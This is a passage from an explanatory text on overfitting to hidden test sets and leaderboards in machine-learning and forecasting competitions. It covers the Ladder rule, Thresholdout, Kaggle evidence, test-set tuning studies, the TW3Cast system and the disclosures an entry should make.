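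Each reported score reveals a little about a hidden test set. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 independent systems could each solve half of such tasks, the highest score would be about 69%, which is 19 points above that system's true ability. Real entries resemble each other and differ in quality, so the actual bias is probably much smaller.

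Hiding the test data has another weakness in forecasting because the outcomes have already happened, and a team may know from the news that sales collapsed in a given spring. Only registering forecasts before the outcomes occur rules this out. Luck can still affect which model wins, so estimating the winner's true error requires data from another period that wasn't used to select it. Registration also requires waiting out the forecast horizon, and one round tests the models in only one set of conditions.

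### The Ladder leaderboard

Kaggle, the largest platform for machine-learning competitions, splits its hidden test data in two. Teams see their scores on the public part during the competition, so they can tune their models to it. The private part decides the final ranking, and teams can't tune to it because they don't see those scores until the competition ends.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a rule that reveals less. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 0.02, and handles each submission as follows:

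1. Compute its loss on the hidden data.
2. Compare it with the team's best published score.
3. If the new loss is lower by more than the step size, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, show the old score again.

Suppose a team's first submission scores 0.500 and its next three score 0.491, 0.474 and 0.462. The leaderboard shows 0.50, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.48. The team doesn't learn that the fourth submission scored better than the third, so it can't base its next submission on a difference that may be luck.

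The proof relies on counting the candidates a search could have reached. With losses between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.02, the published score can improve only about 50 times, however many submissions the team makes. All other submissions get the same uninformative answer, so there are few enough possible histories for a union bound to cover them all. For n hidden cases and k submissions, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, a team that deliberately exploits the scores can produce an error of order √(k/n).

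Blum and Hardt demonstrated this with an attack that combines random guesses by majority vote, like the coin-tossers described earlier. With 4,000 hidden labels, the score on the ordinary leaderboard soon became strongly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed within what chance would produce among random submissions. Their version of the Ladder required an improvement of one standard error of the difference in losses instead of a fixed step. When they also replayed 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition, the rankings barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. This shows that the rule barely affects rankings when there is little overfitting, as in that competition, but not that it reduces overfitting in real competitions.

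The guarantee assumes independent cases, losses with a fixed upper limit and one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The organiser can avoid this by running the rule for each place in the ranking instead of each team. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets participants severely overfit the leaderboard when the sample is small.

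Even without that weakness, the guarantee is too loose to be much use for short series. For 1,000 submissions and the best fixed step, the proof limits the error, at 95% confidence, to about 0.22 with 4,000 independent cases. With 100 cases, the limit is about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The reusable holdout

The Ladder reports only a team's best score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method for an analyst who wants to check many different quantities. The analyst can use the training data freely but reaches the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout:

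1. The organiser sets a tolerance, such as 0.04, and a budget for the number of times the program may reveal something about the holdout.
2. The analyst submits a candidate. The program computes its average loss on the training data and on the holdout.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the tolerance plus some random noise, the program returns the training average.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and reduces the budget by one.
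5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

An analyst whose candidates don't overfit the training data learns almost nothing about the holdout and can keep testing candidates against it. The noise hides the effect of any single observation, which makes it hard to tune a candidate to the peculiarities of the holdout.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise, with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 useless predictors. The analyst kept predictors whose correlation with the outcome had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. Ordinary reuse of the holdout gave an estimated accuracy of over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout's answers stayed within its tolerance of the true values.

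This experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. With 50 candidates, a margin of 0.05, a budget of one and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 5 million holdout cases. The union bound requires about 1,500 if the 50 candidates are fixed in advance.

The proof also assumes that the holdout cases are independent draws from one unchanging source. In practice, if the holdout covers a harder period than the training data, every candidate's training and holdout averages differ by more than the tolerance, and the program uses up its budget even though nobody has overfitted.

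### Evidence from competitions

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Teams had tuned against the public scores throughout each competition, so widespread overfitting should have made those scores better than the private ones. The paper found little sign of this, and even among the best submissions the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

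In most of the exceptions, the test set was small or the public and private data differed systematically. One competition on decoding brain signals had test data from only seven people and split it by person. Another had 400 public test cases and 100 private ones.

When hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores, a little noise can move a team many places between the two leaderboards, so large changes in rank don't prove overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues therefore compared scores instead of ranks. They also questioned whether limiting submissions makes results more reliable, since differences between the public and private data did more harm than reuse of the test data.

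That finding is more worrying than reassuring for forecasters. A competition that splits its test data by time has different conditions in the two parts, as the exceptions did. Roelofs and colleagues also left regression, which includes most forecasting, for later work.

There is less evidence from forecasting competitions. Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six of them, mostly on retail sales, in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (2020). They found no substantial overfitting to a holdout the same length as the forecast horizon, and suggest that feedback from the leaderboard may have helped limit it. The largest of the six competitions had about 210,000 series, but its forecasts covered only 16 days. If the losses of every pair of series had a correlation of just 0.01, those 210,000 series would count as about 100 independent ones.

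In the M5 competition, held on Kaggle in 2020, entrants forecast Walmart's sales over 28 days. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) found that public and private scores on Kaggle usually move together but named M5 as a classic case of drastic divergence. This divergence isn't clean evidence of overfitting, because the public and private scores covered consecutive 28-day periods. The organisers also released the sales for the public period a month before the deadline, so anyone could submit them and get a perfect public score.

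### When everyone tunes on the test set

Unlike a competition, a published benchmark has no private scores that can reveal overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, October 2026) measures what happens when researchers choose settings using the test data. It covers eight models on each of two image benchmarks, MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10, and three language benchmarks, RTE, MRPC and CoLA.

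Each model had 30 runs. Each run used a new random split of the data, trained the model with 30 random settings, and picked one setting by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, for a total of 36,000 trained models across all runs. The gain from test tuning is the difference in test accuracy between the two picks. The last two columns of the table show how many of the eight models overtake another.

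| Benchmark | Average gain, in points | Standard deviation between runs, in points | One model tunes on test data | All models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 4 | 1 |

The gain from tuning on the test data was statistically significant on every benchmark, but in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark it was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. When every model was tuned this way, all the scores rose by similar amounts, and the only changes in the rankings were two pairs of nearly equal models swapping places.

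Comparisons were unfair when only some models were tuned on the test data. On the RTE benchmark, RoBERTa's average score was higher than DeBERTa's when both were tuned on validation data (73.6% to 73.1%) and when both were tuned on test data (74.9% to 74.7%). But DeBERTa with test tuning beat RoBERTa with validation tuning, 74.7% to 73.6%.

Even a gain smaller than the noise in one run can mislead, because averaging 30 runs makes the noise about five times smaller but leaves the bias unchanged. The models also had equal budgets of 30 settings each. A team that tried 3,000 equally good, independent settings would gain about 70% more than one that tried 30, so unequal budgets could change the rankings even if everyone tuned on the test data.

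Fregonara and colleagues note that they tested only random search on randomly split data and included no regression problems. They cite a 2021 review suggesting that overfitting may be worse in regression. The average gain was 0.12 points on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images, but 1.8 points on RTE, which has 2,767 examples, though the tasks differ in other ways too. There is reason to expect larger effects on short series, because 60 months of test data provide far fewer cases than RTE, and the losses may be autocorrelated and have no upper limit.

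Random splits also draw the validation and test data from the same conditions. In forecasting, the test period comes later, so tuning on it reveals which conditions came next. In Xue's search over 96 settings on an artificial series, the setting with the best validation score had an error of 0.633 after the regime changed, while one with a slightly worse validation score had an error of 0.262. A team that tuned on the later period could have chosen the second setting and reported less than half the error of a team that tuned only on the validation data.

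### TW3Cast's selection on training data

A team can compete on a public benchmark without using its test data to choose a model. TW3Cast (Thierry and Rochet, September 2026) combines *foundation models*, networks trained on many series so that they can forecast new ones. The team also made specialist versions of some of these models by training them a little further on the training data of the GIFT-Eval benchmark. For each of the benchmark's 97 configurations, a fixed table specifies a model, an equal-weight blend, or a tournament among the models.

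All these choices rest on 100 to 600 forecast windows per configuration, cut from the end of the training data. Thierry and Rochet used several safeguards:

- To win a tournament, a model that had trained on earlier parts of the same series had to beat the others by 12%, because familiarity with a series flatters its score.
- A winner had to do well on both point forecasts and quantile forecasts. If two models were within 3% of each other, the quantile score decided.
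- If a blend of the two largest models came within 5% of the winner, the system used the blend.
- To choose the margins themselves, they let each rule select models on the older windows and scored its choices on the more recent ones.
- They froze the table before reading any test window.

The system came third among 130 entries, with an average rank of 19.4, compared with 33.8 for the best single foundation model. The table assigns a specialist or a blend to 70 configurations, and that choice beat the tournament on the test data in 69 of them. If the choices had been noise, about half would have won.

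They write that adding a specialist never makes the system worse on its selection criterion, because a specialist enters only by beating the tournament on the backtest. The same is true of any search that keeps its best score so far, including one that overtunes. The 12% margin doesn't apply at this stage either, and the rule favors the specialist when scores are comparable. The test results suggest this did little harm here.

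Thierry and Rochet acknowledge that any system with margins and thresholds can overfit its validation data, and that their own settings depend on this benchmark's mix of frequencies and domains. Their choices also rely on the end of the training data resembling the test period. The paper lists every margin and threshold and describes configurations where all the specialists failed, but it doesn't give the total number of specialists trained.

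### When a language model proposes the candidates

Seven of the top eight GIFT-Eval entries in that ranking, all except TW3Cast, were *agentic*, meaning they use agents or language models to reason about, generate or select forecasts. Some programs ask a language model to write forecasting rules or code, score each proposal on past data and keep the best. Xue points out that the same statistics apply to this kind of search as to a search over hyperparameters. Each scored proposal is another chance of a lucky result, whether it came from a person, a grid search or a language model.

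Xue imitated this kind of search by scoring 120 rules built from past values, other inputs and the hour of the day. The table compares the squared error of the winning rule with that of PatchTST, a neural network.

| Series | Method | Before the change of regime | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Best of 120 rules | 0.020 | 0.611 |
| Artificial | PatchTST | 0.044 | 0.283 |
| German electricity prices | Best of 120 rules | 0.116 | 0.210 |
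| German electricity prices | PatchTST | 0.298 | 0.417 |

On the artificial series, the rule chosen by the search looked twice as good as the network but turned out to be twice as bad. On electricity prices, the chosen rule stayed ahead of the network, although its error nearly doubled. A large search can therefore find a useful rule, but you can't tell from the winning score whether it did.

Language models make the pool harder to count. They can produce hundreds of proposals in an afternoon, and the program may delete the failures. If earlier scores are fed back to the model before its next proposal, the bound has to cover everything it could have proposed. A language model can also generate a convincing explanation for almost any rule, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the rule will last. Its training data may also include information about the test period, and correcting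 for pool size doesn't fix that leak.

Xue suggests using language models before anyone scores a forecast, to turn market rules or technical documents into a few hypotheses. If a team commits to one hypothesis in advance, it has only one candidate to test.

### What an entry should disclose

The formulas for optimism show what information a reader needs to estimate how much of a new top model's lead on a benchmark could be luck.

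| Disclosure | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates tried, including failed runs, random seeds and data preparation | Estimate the pool size K |
| Search rule | Tell whether K is enough or the bound must cover proposals the search could have made |
| Data used for choosing | Find out which scores are optimistic |
| Computing time, for the entry and its rivals | Check whether K is plausible and whether the comparison was fair |
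| Standard error of the lead | Turn the expected luck into units of loss |

Suppose a new entry beats the previous leader by 2%, with a standard error of 1%. If the team chose its model using only training data, a lead that large would arise by luck about 2% of the time between two equally good models. If it picked the best of 50 candidates on the test data, luck alone could produce an average lead of 2.25% when the candidates are equally good and independent, so the 2% lead does not support the claim that the new model is better. Even in the first case, readers have to allow for selection among teams, because the leader is the best of many entries.

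Computing time matters because a team may not have counted its attempts, and because a longer search is an advantage in itself. In Zhang and Zhao's audit, unequal computing time seems to have affected the results more than using the test data to choose models did.

The standard error of the gap between two entries should be computed from their differences in loss and allow for correlation across series and periods. TW3Cast's average rank of 19.4 lies between rivals at 19.2 and 19.7, and the paper gives no standard errors for these gaps. If the difference in rank between two entries had a standard deviation of 20 places across configurations, its average over 97 independent configurations would have a standard error of 2. The 97 configurations come from only 24 datasets, so the true standard error could be as high as 4, and the order of these three entries would be almost no evidence of which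 model is better.

GIFT-Eval already publishes what teams report about each entry's type and whether its training data overlapped with the test data. It could also publish how many candidates each team considered and what data the team used to choose among them. An organiser can count submissions automatically when the test set is hidden, but when it is published, only the teams know how many models they scored.
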